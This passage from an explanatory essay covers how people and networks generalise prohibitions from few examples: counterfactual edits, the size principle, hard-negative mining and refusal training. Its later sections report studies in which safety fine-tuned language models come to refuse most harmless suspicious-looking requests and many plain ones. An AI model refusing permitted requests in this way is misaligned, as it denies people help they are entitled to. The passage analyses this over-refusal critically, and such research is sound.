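Researchers have also tested near misses by asking people to change a labelled sentence as little as possible so that its correct label flips. *CORE* (2022) calls such edits contrast sets or counterfactual data, and calls adding them to a training set counterfactual data augmentation. It cites several studies in which this augmentation made models more reliable on unfamiliar text.

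*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) cites three less encouraging studies. In one, the edits did not help on unfamiliar text. Another found them worthwhile for question answering only if they cost much less than new examples, and the third found that they cost about the same.

Joshi and He explain the mixed results with a task in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence says a lady is standing next to her two children, who are eating a pizza. "The two children near the lady are eating something" follows from it, but no longer does when an editor changes "eating" to "drinking". A model can learn from this pair that the verb matters, but because every other word is the same in both versions, it can also learn to look only at verbs. It will then miss the error when someone changes "two children"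 to "three children".

They also analyzed the effect in a simple linear model where some features reliably indicate the label and others merely correlate with it. If the edits change all the reliable features, the model learns to ignore the misleading ones. If the edits change only some of them, the unedited reliable features look as irrelevant to the model as the misleading ones. Under their assumptions, training with edits gives worse results than training without them whenever the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

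To test this on real text, they trained the language model RoBERTa on 700 sentence pairs and 700 edited versions, using one type of edit at a time. For comparison, they trained it on about the same number of ordinary pairs. The table shows its percentage accuracy on four types of edit.

| Training data | Tested on: word replaced | Words inserted | Number changed | Negation changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
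| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace a word | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace a phrase | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words helped with inserted words and hurt on the other three types shown. Training on replaced phrases, a broader type of edit, carried over better. On a second task, answering yes/no questions about a passage, the model trained on replaced words did better than the comparison model on all five types tested, although the gain on negation was within the variation between runs. So edits can sometimes help with features they do not change. Edits made up only 7% of the training data for the second task, compared with half for the first, which may have limited the harm to other types.

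Accuracy on a separate collection of sentence pairs also rose when Joshi and He used more types of edit without increasing the total number of examples. *CORE* builds on this finding by retrieving related text and having GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, use it to write more varied edits.

The four-feature example shows how a narrow set of near misses can mislead. The false invoice (1111) and the pirate's letter (0111) together leave eight rules, all of which require feature 1. A trained network has to apply one of them. If it applies the rule that requires only feature 1, it will forbid every request to get money from someone, including the charity's honest letter.

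Classifiers for harmful posts have made this mistake. In *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2022) trained models to detect hate speech and sexism, some with minimally edited posts in the training data and some without. They tested the models on hateful and harmless tweets that mentioned gender or other identities, and on HateCheck, a set of test cases designed to expose errors in hate-speech detectors. These are the results for BERT, an older language model.

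| Task and test | Harmless posts flagged: without edits | With edits | Harmful posts missed: without edits | With edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |

The edits reduced the number of missed posts in every test, and a combined measure of accuracy rose each time. But in three of the four tests the models also flagged more harmless posts. The share of harmless tweets that the sexism model flagged more than doubled. This is surprising because every edit in its training set turned a sexist post into a harmless one, and these harmless near misses should have taught the model to flag less.

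Sen and colleagues trace the problem to edits of identity words. If an editor makes a sexist post harmless by removing the word "women", the model can learn that the word made the post sexist. It then flags posts in which women describe their own experience of sexism. Correcting this would require a training set that also includes harmless posts that keep the word.

The exception in the table fits this explanation. More than half of the hate-speech edits changed words that express emotion, and the model trained on them learned to classify sentences such as "I absolutely adore Muslims" as harmless. In a separate comparison, Sen and colleagues trained models on edits to identity words, on more general edits such as adding a negation, and on an equal mixture of the two. For hate speech, the mixture produced fewer false alarms than edits to identity words alone, with no loss of overall accuracy.

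## How far do people extend a prohibition after seeing a few violations?

Sen and colleagues gave their classifiers harmless versions of harmful posts, but children learning a rule rarely get such comparisons. In *Rational learners and parochial norms* (2023), Partington, Nichols and Kushnir cite an analysis of conversations between parents and young children. The parents seldom taught moral rules explicitly, and when they did, they mostly said "no!" or "don't!" Children still work out what a rule covers, and some psychologists think they use statistical reasoning that favours narrow rules.

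### The size principle

Suppose a babysitter is working out which drinks a family forbids. The kitchen holds 16 drinks: four fizzy ones, four fruit juices and eight unsweetened drinks such as water and milk. The parents forbid either the four fizzy drinks or all eight sweet ones, and the babysitter at first considers the two rules equally likely. Then a parent scolds a child for drinking cola.

If each scolding is a random draw from the forbidden drinks, the chance that it concerns cola is 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. After one scolding over cola, the narrow rule is therefore twice as likely as the broad one. After three scoldings, all over fizzy drinks, the odds are 2 × 2 × 2, or 8 to 1, in favor of the narrow rule, a probability of 89%.

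A rule *h* that covers |*h*| cases gives a particular series of *n* examples a likelihood of (1/|*h*|)ⁿ. Psychologists call the resulting preference for the smallest rule that fits the examples the size principle. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, illustrates it with a friend who owns dice with between 6 and 10 sides, picks one and rolls it 12 times. Every roll comes up below 6. Any of the dice could produce these rolls, but a six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to do so as a ten-sided one.

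A learner that only eliminates rules would learn nothing from the second and third scoldings, because both rules forbid every fizzy drink. Under the size principle, the fact that nobody was scolded over juice counts as evidence for the narrower rule. By the same reasoning, a thousand more requests about burglary, forgery and intimidation would make a learner increasingly sure that the developer meant to forbid only those three offences. Taken to the extreme, the principle favours a rule that forbids only the examples, so people must also have a prior sense of which rules are plausible.

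The preference for the narrow rule disappears if the examples aren't drawn specifically from the forbidden category. Suppose the babysitter picks drinks at random and asks a parent about each. The chance of picking cola is 1/16 whichever rule is true, and the parent forbids it under both, so the odds stay even however many fizzy drinks come up. The odds also don't change if the babysitter knows that the children never touch juice, because the parents would scold them only over fizzy drinks under either rule. Violations collected because they were easy to find are equally poor evidence that a rule is narrow.

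### Who a rule applies to

Partington and colleagues tested the size principle on rules that might apply to one group or to everyone. They showed 480 adults an island with about 100 inhabitants. In most versions, the inhabitants belonged to two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore a ribbon. Participants watched a video that identified four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, as breaking the rule. They then judged other ribbon-wearers, including a visitor from a third group, the Zorgs.

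The researchers varied the size of the group that supplied the violations. If the rule covered everyone, four random violations would all come from a particular 20% minority one time in 625. Four from an 80% majority would be much more likely. The table compares the participants with a model that follows the size principle and starts with no preference between the two rules.

| Share of the island in the group shown | Model applies the rule to the other group | Adults apply it to the other group | Adults apply it to the visitor | Children apply it to the other group |
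|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Under 1% | 28% | 42% | 52% |
| 50% | 6% | 39% | 48% | Not tested |
| 80% | 29% | 48% | 53% | 55% |

Adults extended the rule less when the violations came from a smaller group, as the size principle predicts. But they extended it far more often than the model did. Partington and colleagues suggest that people start with a bias towards rules that apply to everyone.

That bias can't fully explain the results if everyone shares it. To match the 28% in the first row, the model would need starting odds of about 240 to 1 in favour of the broader rule. With those odds, it would apply the rule to the other group 99% of the time in the last row, where adults did so only 48% of the time. Adults may have given the four examples less weight than the model did because they didn't see them as random draws. They may also have differed in their starting expectations, which an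 average wouldn't show.

Adults applied the rule to the visitor more often than to the other group on the island, even though they had not seen the visitor's kind before. This may be because members of the other group had been standing there in ribbons without being singled out in the video, whereas the visitor arrived later.

The 120 children were aged five to eight. When the group shown was a minority, the seven- and eight-year-olds restricted the rule to that group in 17 of 51 usable trials, compared with 8 of 45 when it was a majority. The five- and six-year-olds did so in 4 of 47 and 7 of 45 trials, respectively, so they mostly extended the rule to others in both conditions. Language models can also extend a prohibition too far after refusal training.

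### Doing and allowing

A rule against stealing forbids people to steal but doesn't usually require them to stop others from stealing. Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, argue that the size principle can explain how people learn such distinctions. Acts that cause an outcome are a subset of the ways a person can cause it or let it happen, so a learner who sees only violations of the first kind should prefer the narrower rule. Rival theories attribute such distinctions to emotion or to an innate "moral grammar", modelled on Noam Chomsky's theory of language.

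*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the work, describes experiments in which participants saw violations where someone did something that caused an outcome. Participants counted other acts that caused the outcome as violations too, but not cases in which someone merely failed to prevent it. To teach them that the rule covered omissions, the researchers had to include omissions among the violations. If the babysitter reasoned this way, they would not conclude from a scolding for pouring cola that a child must also stop a younger sister from pouring some.

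*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that participants inferred a rule against acts from a single violation. After one example, the size principle alone favors such a rule only modestly, by 2 to 1 if the broader rule covers twice as many cases. Participants therefore probably expected rules to be about acts before they saw any violation.

Ayars and Nichols wanted to know whether people could have learned that expectation from other rules. They call a general belief about what rules are like an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In their first study, some participants learned three rules against producing an outcome and others learned three rules against allowing one. All of them then had to work out a new rule, and those who had learned the rules against allowing were more likely to think it also prohibited allowing.

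In the second study, three such rules had more effect than one. In the third, participants read about laws that either did or did not punish accidents. Those who read about laws that did were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents too.

The expectation can therefore change within one experiment. This supports the view that people learn it from the rules around them, most of which concern acts, though an innate expectation could also change with new evidence. Either way, the number of violations a person needs to see depends on the rules they already know. Someone used to rules against allowing harm might not need an example of an omission to infer that a new rule covers omissions.

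### Acts that no rule mentions

People also have to decide whether acts that their rules don't mention are allowed. The legal scholar John Mikhail describes two principles for deciding this. The natural liberty principle permits anything not explicitly forbidden, while the residual prohibition principle forbids anything not explicitly permitted.

Nichols and Gaus (2018), in *Unspoken Rules*, predicted that people would choose between the principles according to the rules they had learned, and their experiments supported this. People who learned prohibitions tended to treat a new act as permitted, while those who learned permissions tended to treat it as forbidden. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, repeated the test with 120 adults and extended it to 103 children aged four to six. Participants heard two rules about mice on a farm, one about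 the red barn and one about the yellow barn, and then judged whether a mouse could enter the green barn. Adults answered on a scale from 1 (not permissible) to 6 (permissible), and children said whether it was okay.

| Rules about the red and yellow barns | Adults' average rating for the green barn | Children who said it was okay |
|---|---|---|
| Mice may enter | 1.93 | 11 of 34 |
| Mice must not enter | 5.74 | 25 of 35 |
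| Mice must enter | 4.02 | 10 of 33 |

The children resembled the adults when they learned permissions or prohibitions, although the result for permissions narrowly missed statistical significance. After learning prohibitions, older children were more likely than younger ones to allow the new act. When the rules said that mice must enter two barns, children tended to forbid entering the third. Adults leaned towards allowing it, but their average was not reliably above the middle of the scale.

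Nichols and Gaus based their prediction on pedagogical sampling, the assumption that a teacher knows the rules and chooses the most informative examples. A teacher who wanted to forbid three barns would have mentioned all three. Some participants in *Moral Learning in the Open Society* (Gaus and Nichols, 2017) gave this reason themselves. One reasoned that if mice had to stay out of the green barn, the rules would have included that.

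People seem more inclined to permit a new act after learning prohibitions than to forbid one after learning permissions. In two of Gaus and Nichols's experiments, participants who learned prohibitions reliably treated the new act as permitted, while those who learned permissions answered no differently from chance. People who learned one rule of each type also tended to treat the new act as permitted. Gaus and Nichols think this is a good default for a changing society because it leaves people free to try new things.

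The adults in Stegall and colleagues' study read that the mice's rule book had "only two rules", so they had good reason to treat the prohibitions as a complete list. In the island experiment, the islanders in ribbons were examples of a rule that nobody had stated. This difference may explain why the results seem to conflict with the island experiment, in which many adults extended a prohibition to a group that had supplied no violations. Similarly, someone who took the three forbidden requests about burglary, forgery and intimidation for a complete list would help with the plan to get the aunt's savings, while someone who took them for examples of a wider category might refuse.

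Nichols and Gaus found that people were less inclined to assume an unmentioned act was permitted if it could cause harm. This would favour refusing the request about the aunt even if the three examples were a complete list.

### How a permitted example can widen a prohibition

Permitted examples usually limit how far people generalise, but a distant one can make them generalise further. Voorspoels, Navarro and colleagues (*How do people learn from negative evidence?*, 2015) studied factual claims rather than prohibitions. Their "negative" examples are things that lack a property, so they correspond to permitted examples here.

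In the first experiment, 175 psychology students read, for instance, that Mozart's music elicits alpha waves in the brain, then judged how likely other sounds were to do the same. Averaged over several topics, they gave a 35% chance that the property extended to a neighbouring group, such as rock music. When they also learned that something much more remote, such as the sound of a falling rock, lacked the property, the average rose to 54%. When they learned instead that Metallica's music lacked it, almost none of them proposed that all music had it.

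The effect depended on how people thought the contrasting example was chosen. In a later experiment with 200 American adults, one group believed that earlier participants had picked it because it was helpful, while the other believed that those participants had drawn it at random from 49 face-down cards. The distant example increased generalisation only in the first group. *Negative evidence and inductive generalisation* (2007) reports that adding a contrasting example also supports generalisation in preschoolers and older children.

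The babysitter's problem shows why a distant example can widen a rule. Suppose a parent says that the children may drink water. Both possible rules allow water, so this eliminates neither. But the narrow rule permits 12 drinks and the broad rule permits eight. If the parent picked a permitted drink at random, the chance of picking water was 1/12 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one, so the odds shift towards the broad rule by a factor of 1.5.

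The shift is larger if the babysitter thinks the parent is trying to be helpful. A helpful parent who forbade only fizzy drinks would probably have mentioned juice to settle the question. In Voorspoels and colleagues' model, a helpful teacher chooses each example in proportion to how strongly a learner would believe the correct rule after seeing it. For the 16 drinks, the model shifts the odds by 2.25 to 1 towards the broad rule. With a thousand drinks in the kitchen, nearly all of them unsweetened, both shifts would almost vanish, so the model needs a small set of alternatives the teacher might have mentioned.

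A learner that only eliminates rules gains little from a permitted example that is very different from the forbidden ones, such as the request for advice about cheering up a sister. A person who believes a teacher chose that example deliberately can learn more from it, and so may extend the prohibition further. To convey a narrow prohibition to people, a teacher should therefore choose permitted examples that are similar to the forbidden ones, such as juice, over obviously harmless ones.

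### Exceptions, purposes and moral change

Shaun Nichols brought this work together in his 2021 book *Rational Rules*. In a review, May doubts that statistical learning from other people's judgements can account for everything people know about moral rules. Parents tell children not to lie but rarely list the exceptions. May thinks children learn many of these from experience, for example by noticing that nobody punishes white lies or feels much hurt by them, and work out others by thinking. Nichols argues that reward and punishment can't explain moral judgement without some mental representation of rules, but his argument is compatible with both kinds of learning.

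May also points out that many ordinary wrongs are omissions, such as unpaid debts and forgotten birthdays. The size principle can accommodate them if learners see omissions among the violations, and May takes Nichols to accept that some rules are broad enough to cover omissions. A theory of moral learning still has to explain how people acquire so many of these broad rules.

Moral change is harder for the theory to explain, because its learners mostly rely on what parents and society treat as violations. Nichols suggests that different evidence could lead people to more inclusive rules. May answers with the example of American attitudes towards gay people, which changed across age groups and religious denominations. May thinks many people changed their minds because they loved a friend or relative who had come out and could not reconcile that with condemning others. On this account, they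 noticed a conflict among their own beliefs and did not need an authority to give them new labelled examples.

*Learning social rules* accepts that narrow generalisation makes sense for arbitrary rules but objects to it for moral ones. People can ask what purpose a rule serves and extend it to other cases where that purpose applies. They can also recognise a loophole as a case where the rule fails to serve its purpose. If the babysitter knew the parents were worried about sugar, one scolding over cola would be enough to show that juice was forbidden too.

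## Which negatives matter when a network learns by contrast?

A network that learns only from labelled examples gets no explanation of a rule's purpose, and choosing near misses by hand is slow. Developers can instead use the network's mistakes to decide which examples to add. This practice, called hard-negative mining, comes from computer vision, where a negative is an item outside the class being learned. When that class is a forbidden category, the negatives are the permitted examples.

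### The mining loop

Early face detectors moved a small window across a photograph and classified each position as a face or background. A detector of this type can meet 100,000 background windows for every object, and most of them look nothing like the object. Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, trace the standard remedy to Sung and Poggio's work on faces in the mid-1990s. It is a loop:

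1. Train the detector on all the labelled faces and a small random set of background windows.
2. Run it on more images and collect its false alarms, the background windows that it classifies as faces.
3. Add the false alarms to the training set as background, and retrain.
4. Repeat with the new detector, which makes different mistakes.

Sung and Poggio gathered 6,189 face-like "near miss" patterns this way. Unlike Winston's program, the detector needed no teacher to choose them.

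Felzenszwalb and colleagues, who built detectors that recognise an object by its parts, later proved that a version of the loop works for support vector machines, which separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. The loop drops examples that lie safely beyond the margin and adds examples that violate it. It ends at the same boundary as training on the whole dataset would, so the easy examples don't affect the result, however many there are. No such proof covers the version researchers used for neural networks, which they usually ran for only one round.

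A deep network learns through hundreds of thousands of small updates, so stopping to search for errors would slow its training badly. Shrivastava and colleagues moved the search inside each update. Their detector takes two images with about 4,000 candidate regions, computes its error on every region, discards near-duplicates, and learns only from the 128 with the largest errors. The usual rule of thumb was to sample background regions that partly overlapped an object, which left out some rare but confusing regions away from any object. With one of their networks, the new method improved a standard accuracy score by 2.4 percentage points over that rule.

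A network sometimes learns better from smaller errors than from the largest ones. In *FaceNet*, Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015) trained a network to turn each photograph of a face into a point, so that photographs of the same person lie close together. Each training item is a triplet: an anchor photograph, a match (another photograph of the same person) and a stranger (a photograph of someone else). The stranger's squared distance from the anchor should exceed the match's by a margin of 0.2. If the match is at a squared distance of 0.5, a stranger at 0.9 is already beyond the margin and has no effect on training. Schroff and colleagues call a stranger at 0.6 semi-hard, because it is further away than the match but still inside the margin.

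A stranger at 0.3 would produce a larger error. But always using the hardest strangers could make the network collapse early in training and give every face the same output. Schroff and colleagues used semi-hard ones to reduce this risk. They also avoided searching the whole dataset for the hardest examples, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would dominate the search results.

### How the loss weights each negative

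Many networks now learn from a loss called InfoNCE, which compares one match with many negatives at once. A loss is a number that training tries to reduce. Let *s*₊ be the similarity between an item and its match, and *s*ᵢ its similarity to negative *i*, each between −1 and 1. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between similarities:

*L* = −log [ e^(*s*₊/τ) / (e^(*s*₊/τ) + Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/τ)) ]

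The loss falls as the match becomes more similar and the negatives become less so. To find how hard training pushes on negative *i*, differentiate the loss with respect to *s*ᵢ:

∂*L*/∂*s*ᵢ = (1/τ) × e^(*s*ᵢ/τ) / (e^(*s*₊/τ) + Σⱼ e^(*s*ⱼ/τ))

Only e^(*s*ᵢ/τ) differs from one negative to another. Each negative's share of the total push, called its softmax weight, is therefore e^(*s*ᵢ/τ) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the negatives. The table shows the shares for three negatives at four temperatures.

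| Temperature | Similarity 0.9 | Similarity 0.5 | Similarity 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 98.2% | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 47.2% | 31.6% | 21.2% |

At a temperature of 0.1, one negative with a similarity of 0.9 counts as much as 2,981 negatives with a similarity of 0.1. At 0.2, it counts as much as 55 of them.

The loss thus gives hard negatives more weight automatically, but only those included in training. Suppose the match has a similarity of 0.9, the temperature is 0.1, and all 100 negatives have a similarity of 0.1. The negatives' combined push is then about 3% of its maximum. Replacing one of them with a negative at 0.9 raises it to 51%, so developers still have a reason to search for hard negatives before training.

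### The most useful negatives and the harmful ones

Cai, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?*, measured how much negatives at each level of difficulty contribute. Their network learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, without category labels. It had to match two altered versions of the same photograph, with other photographs as negatives. At each training step, the researchers ranked the negatives by similarity and removed some. After training, they tested how well a simple classifier could recognise ImageNet's categories from the network's output.

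Training on only the hardest 5% of negatives lowered accuracy by about 0.7 percentage points compared with training on all of them. Training on only the next 5% lowered it by 15 points, and on the 5% after that, by 47 points. Cai and colleagues conclude that the hardest 5% are both necessary and sufficient. "Necessary" is a little strong, because training on the other 95% came within about 5 points of full accuracy, although this used 19 times as many negatives and still did worse than the hardest 5% alone.

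Removing the hardest 0.1% of negatives, however, raised accuracy from 64.8% to 66.3% at a temperature of 0.07. At the default temperature of 0.2, where those negatives carry less weight, the gain was only 0.2 points and within the variation between runs.

Many of these negatives belonged to the same category as the photograph they were compared with. This training treats two photographs of the same breed of dog as a mismatch, so the network learns to emphasise superficial differences between them. Cai and colleagues used the category labels to separate same-category negatives from the rest. At the lower temperature, removing only the same-category negatives from the top 0.1% raised accuracy to 66.4%, while removing only the others lowered it to 63.7%. The hardest negatives therefore helped when they belonged to another category.

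*Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* reaches the same conclusion with a different method. The method multiplies each negative's contribution to the loss by a factor that grows exponentially with similarity, at a rate set by β. It also estimates how much of the total comes from hidden matches and subtracts that. The method raised accuracy by 7.3 percentage points on the image dataset STL10 and by 3 points on CIFAR100, but made little difference on a third dataset. On STL10, it took 60 passes through the data to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400.

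Raising β too far made the results worse. The researchers then used the true labels to supply genuine matches, which made the correction for hidden matches accurate. With this change, accuracy rose with β until it levelled off. This suggests that wrong labels caused the damage, not the difficulty of the negatives.

### False negatives in text retrieval

False negatives here are matches that are treated as mismatches in training. They are common in data for text retrieval, where a network learns to find passages that answer a question. For MS MARCO, a large set of search questions, human assessors looked at a few passages per question and marked the relevant ones. Developers treat all the other passages as negatives, and mining selects those most similar to the question, including some that answer it.

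Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARHN*, give an example from another dataset. The question is when the United States adopted the Pledge of Allegiance. In the labelled match, Congress formally adopted it in 1942, while in a mined "negative", Congress officially recognised it on June 22, 1942. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (2026) points out that training on such negatives penalises the network for correct predictions.

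In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and then GPT-4o to check the mined negatives in seven datasets. By their counts, 326,301 of 485,823 questions in MS MARCO (67%) had at least one false negative, although their text gives a maximum of 56%. They trained the same retrieval network on the original data and on three corrected versions. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the network ranks its top ten results.

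| Treatment of false negatives | Average over 16 test collections | Average over the 7 unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Left in place | 0.508 | 0.425 |
| Whole question discarded | 0.506 | 0.423 |
| False negatives removed | 0.511 | 0.431 |
| False negatives relabelled as matches | 0.515 | 0.445 |

Correcting the labels worked best, and it helped most on unfamiliar material. Discarding every affected question gave slightly worse results than leaving the errors in.

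Checking every passage with a large language model is expensive, so many developers use a similarity threshold instead. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) keeps only negatives that score below 95% of the match's score. *RzenEmbed* (2025) leaves a negative out of the InfoNCE sum if it is too similar to the match. Thakur and colleagues object that a fixed cut-off ignores differences between individual questions. The cut-off also removes the closest genuine negatives, and Cai and colleagues' network did worse without those.

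A negative that is hard at the start of training can become easy later. *Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) therefore checks each negative's score during training and replaces those that have become easy.

Choi and colleagues replaced the OpenAI models with freely available ones. A language model first searches each passage for a sentence that helps answer the question, then ranks the sentences it finds. A negative that ranks above the labelled match is relabelled as a match, while one that ranks below it but still contains part of an answer is dropped. Passages with no answer remain negatives. With the same starting data as Thakur and colleagues, the method raised the average across 16 collections from 0.508 to 0.521. Relabelling alone reached 0.511 and dropping alone 0.510.

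Those results used a labelling model with 32 billion weights. With an 8-billion-weight model, the average fell to 0.501, below the score with no correction. The smaller model relabelled or dropped 70% of the mined negatives, compared with 38% for the larger one, so it probably discarded many good examples. Even the larger model agreed only modestly with human judges, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

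A developer who searches unlabelled user requests for permitted ones that resemble violations would face the same difficulty. The requests most similar to known violations would be the most useful for training if they were harmless, but they are also the most likely to be violations themselves.

### Mining for refusal training

Developers can also apply the loop to refusal training, where the mined examples are requests that the model answered but should have refused. Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, tried this on two safety-trained Llama models, with 8 billion and 3 billion weights. They took 5,000 harmful requests worded to disguise their purpose and sampled 64 answers to each from the model. Three guard models judged every answer, and it counted as harmful if at least two of them flagged it. A request's hardness is the share of its 64 answers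 that were harmful.

The 8B model gave no harmful answers to 2,607 of the requests, so there was nothing to correct. It gave only harmful answers to another five, so there was no safe answer to train on. Gupta and colleagues paired each of the remaining 2,388 requests with one of the model's own safe answers. The same procedure left 2,488 requests for the 3B model. Many of the remaining requests were still easy, with 31% of the 8B model's pool drawing harmful answers less than 5% of the time. The researchers therefore compared the models after training on half of each pool, or about 1,200 harmful requests.

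They used five training sets:

- **Hard:** the hardest half of the pool.
- **Random:** a random half of the pool.
- **Control:** the same number of ordinary harmless requests.
- **Hard-Mixed:** the hardest half, alternating one to one with harmless requests that look suspicious.
- **Random-Mixed:** the random half, alternating with the same harmless requests.

The suspicious-looking requests are permitted requests that are similar to the disguised ones. The table shows the results on new requests. The first figure in each cell is for the 8B model and the second is for the 3B model.

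| Training set | Disguised harmful requests answered harmfully | Suspicious-looking harmless requests refused | Plain harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% / 20.1% | 22.4% / 14.3% | 4.5% / 5.1% |
| Control | 12.8% / 11.8% | 32.4% / 17.6% | 4.7% / 4.1% |
| Hard | 2.1% / 1.1% | 83.8% / 90.0% | 32.0% / 55.1% |
| Random | 3.1% / 0.9% | 78.6% / 91.4% | 35.7% / 43.5% |
| Hard-Mixed | 5.1% / 3.4% | 49.0% / 66.2% | 14.3% / 19.0% |
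| Random-Mixed | 7.9% / 6.8% | 30.0% / 52.4% | 16.7% / 13.7% |

Training on harmful requests alone cut the 8B model's harmful-compliance rate from 11.5% to between 2% and 3%. But it also made the model refuse most harmless requests that looked suspicious. On a second set of such requests, refusals rose from 20% to 80% after training on the hardest half of the pool, and to 74% after training on the random half. Every harmful request in the pool was disguised, so the model could have fitted them all by refusing anything in that style. Style can't be the whole explanation, though, because the model also refused about a third of plain harmless requests.

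Mixing in permitted neighbours contradicts the rule based on style. It lowered the 8B model's refusals of suspicious-looking requests to between 30% and 51% across the two sets, still well above their original level, and raised harmful compliance by 3 to 5 percentage points.

One reason may be how Gupta and colleagues chose the permitted neighbours. They sampled four of the model's answers to each request and kept the request if at least one wasn't a refusal. For the 8B model, this excluded about 9% of the harmless requests, which were probably the ones it most needed to learn to answer, because it had refused them every time. Other remedies for over-refusal train on harmless requests that a model wrongly declines.

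Gupta and colleagues report that, on one of their three safety tests, the original 8B model answered 3.2% of harmful requests, compared with 2.9% after Hard-Mixed training and 4.4% after Random-Mixed training. These figures don't support their claim that harmful compliance after mixing stayed well below the original level on all three tests.

### The hardest half or a random half?

Without the permitted neighbours, choosing the hardest requests made little difference to harmful compliance. With them, it reduced harmful compliance but increased refusals of harmless requests. Compared with Random-Mixed training, Hard-Mixed training led the 8B model to give 28 fewer harmful answers per 1,000 disguised harmful requests and to refuse 190 more of every 1,000 suspicious-looking harmless requests. The 3B model gave 34 fewer harmful answers and refused 138 more harmless requests per 1,000.

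Choosing by difficulty may therefore have affected the models' readiness to refuse more than their ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the random half, which includes easier requests, teaches finer distinctions. Wrong labels could also contribute. If a harmless request was mislabeled as harmful and the guard models misjudged the answers to it, the request would look very hard, and training on it would teach the model to refuse a permitted request.

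The comparison probably understates the value of mining. Both halves came from a pool that already excluded the requests the model always handled safely, and a random half contains about half of the hardest requests. A random sample from the original 5,000 would have been a clearer test. Gupta and colleagues also list only one random seed, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

### Choosing violations for coverage

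A developer can also choose violations that are as different from each other as possible, as an ideal teacher of a simple rule would. Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, measured similarity by a model's internal activity instead of the wording of the requests. They collected 1,494 prompts from 32 papers on defeating safeguards and recorded the internal activity each one produced in Mistral-7B, which has had little safety training. Prompts that the papers classed as different techniques often produced similar activity, so a training set could look varied but still be repetitive.

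Kang and colleagues' method reduces the activity each prompt produces to a point in a 25-dimensional space. It then repeatedly adds the prompt furthest from its nearest neighbour among those already chosen. They trained Mistral on 50 to 100 prompts selected this way, or on the same number chosen at random, together with a fixed set of harmless instructions. They tested each version on two sets of 2,000 harmful prompts and counted explicit refusals.

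| Harmful prompts in training | First test: coverage | First test: random | Second test: coverage | Second test: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 141 | 125 | 174 | 169 |
| 60 | 388 | 376 | 382 | 363 |
| 80 | 437 | 402 | 690 | 660 |
| 100 | 498 | 461 | 940 | 905 |

Prompts chosen for coverage did better than random ones at every size, but never by more than 37 refusals out of 2,000, or about two percentage points. Adding prompts usually helped more. Going from 50 random prompts to 60 added 251 refusals on the first test, while choosing the 50 for coverage added 16. On that test, 80 prompts chosen for coverage did as well as 90 chosen at random, with 437 refusals each. On the second test, choosing for coverage helped less than adding ten random prompts.

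Kang and colleagues say that coverage helps most when the training set is smallest, because random choice is then more likely to select duplicates. But the gaps in their table are largest at 100 prompts on both tests, which suggests the opposite. The comparison also counts only refusals of harmful prompts, so it can't show whether coverage increased over-refusal.

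## Do known offenders help a detector catch kinds it has never seen?

Even a varied set of violations can leave out a kind of harm that nobody has thought of. Engineers who build detectors for faulty parts, tumours or network attacks face the same problem, because they have only a few known examples and want to catch new kinds too. In their experiments, the known examples sometimes help a detector catch new kinds and sometimes make it worse at catching them.

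### Open-space risk

Most classifiers assign every input to one of the classes they were trained on. *Toward Open Set Recognition* (Scheirer, de Rezende Rocha and colleagues, 2013) defined a harder task, called open-set recognition. Test inputs may belong to classes absent from training, and the classifier must be able to label them unknown. A linear support vector machine can't do this because it divides the space of possible inputs with a flat boundary. If it learns to separate dogs from frogs and birds, it will label everything on the dogs' side a dog, including a raccoon.

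Scheirer and colleagues measure the problem with open-space risk, the share of the accepted region that lies far from any training example of the class:

*R*(*f*) = ∫_O *f*(*x*) d*x* / ∫_S *f*(*x*) d*x*

Here *f*(*x*) is 1 where the classifier recognises the class and 0 elsewhere. S is a large ball that contains all the training examples of the class, and O is the part of S far from those examples. Minimising this risk alone would favour a classifier that recognises very little, so the full objective adds a weighted measure of errors on the training data.

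Suppose the training examples fill a disc of radius 1, and S is a disc of radius 10. A classifier that accepts half of S, including all the examples, accepts an area of 50π. All but π of that is open space, so the risk is 98%. A classifier that accepts only a disc of radius 1.2 around the examples has a risk of 31%. With ten features instead of two, the same 20% margin gives a risk of 84%, because volume grows with the tenth power of the radius.

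### Two ways to draw the boundary

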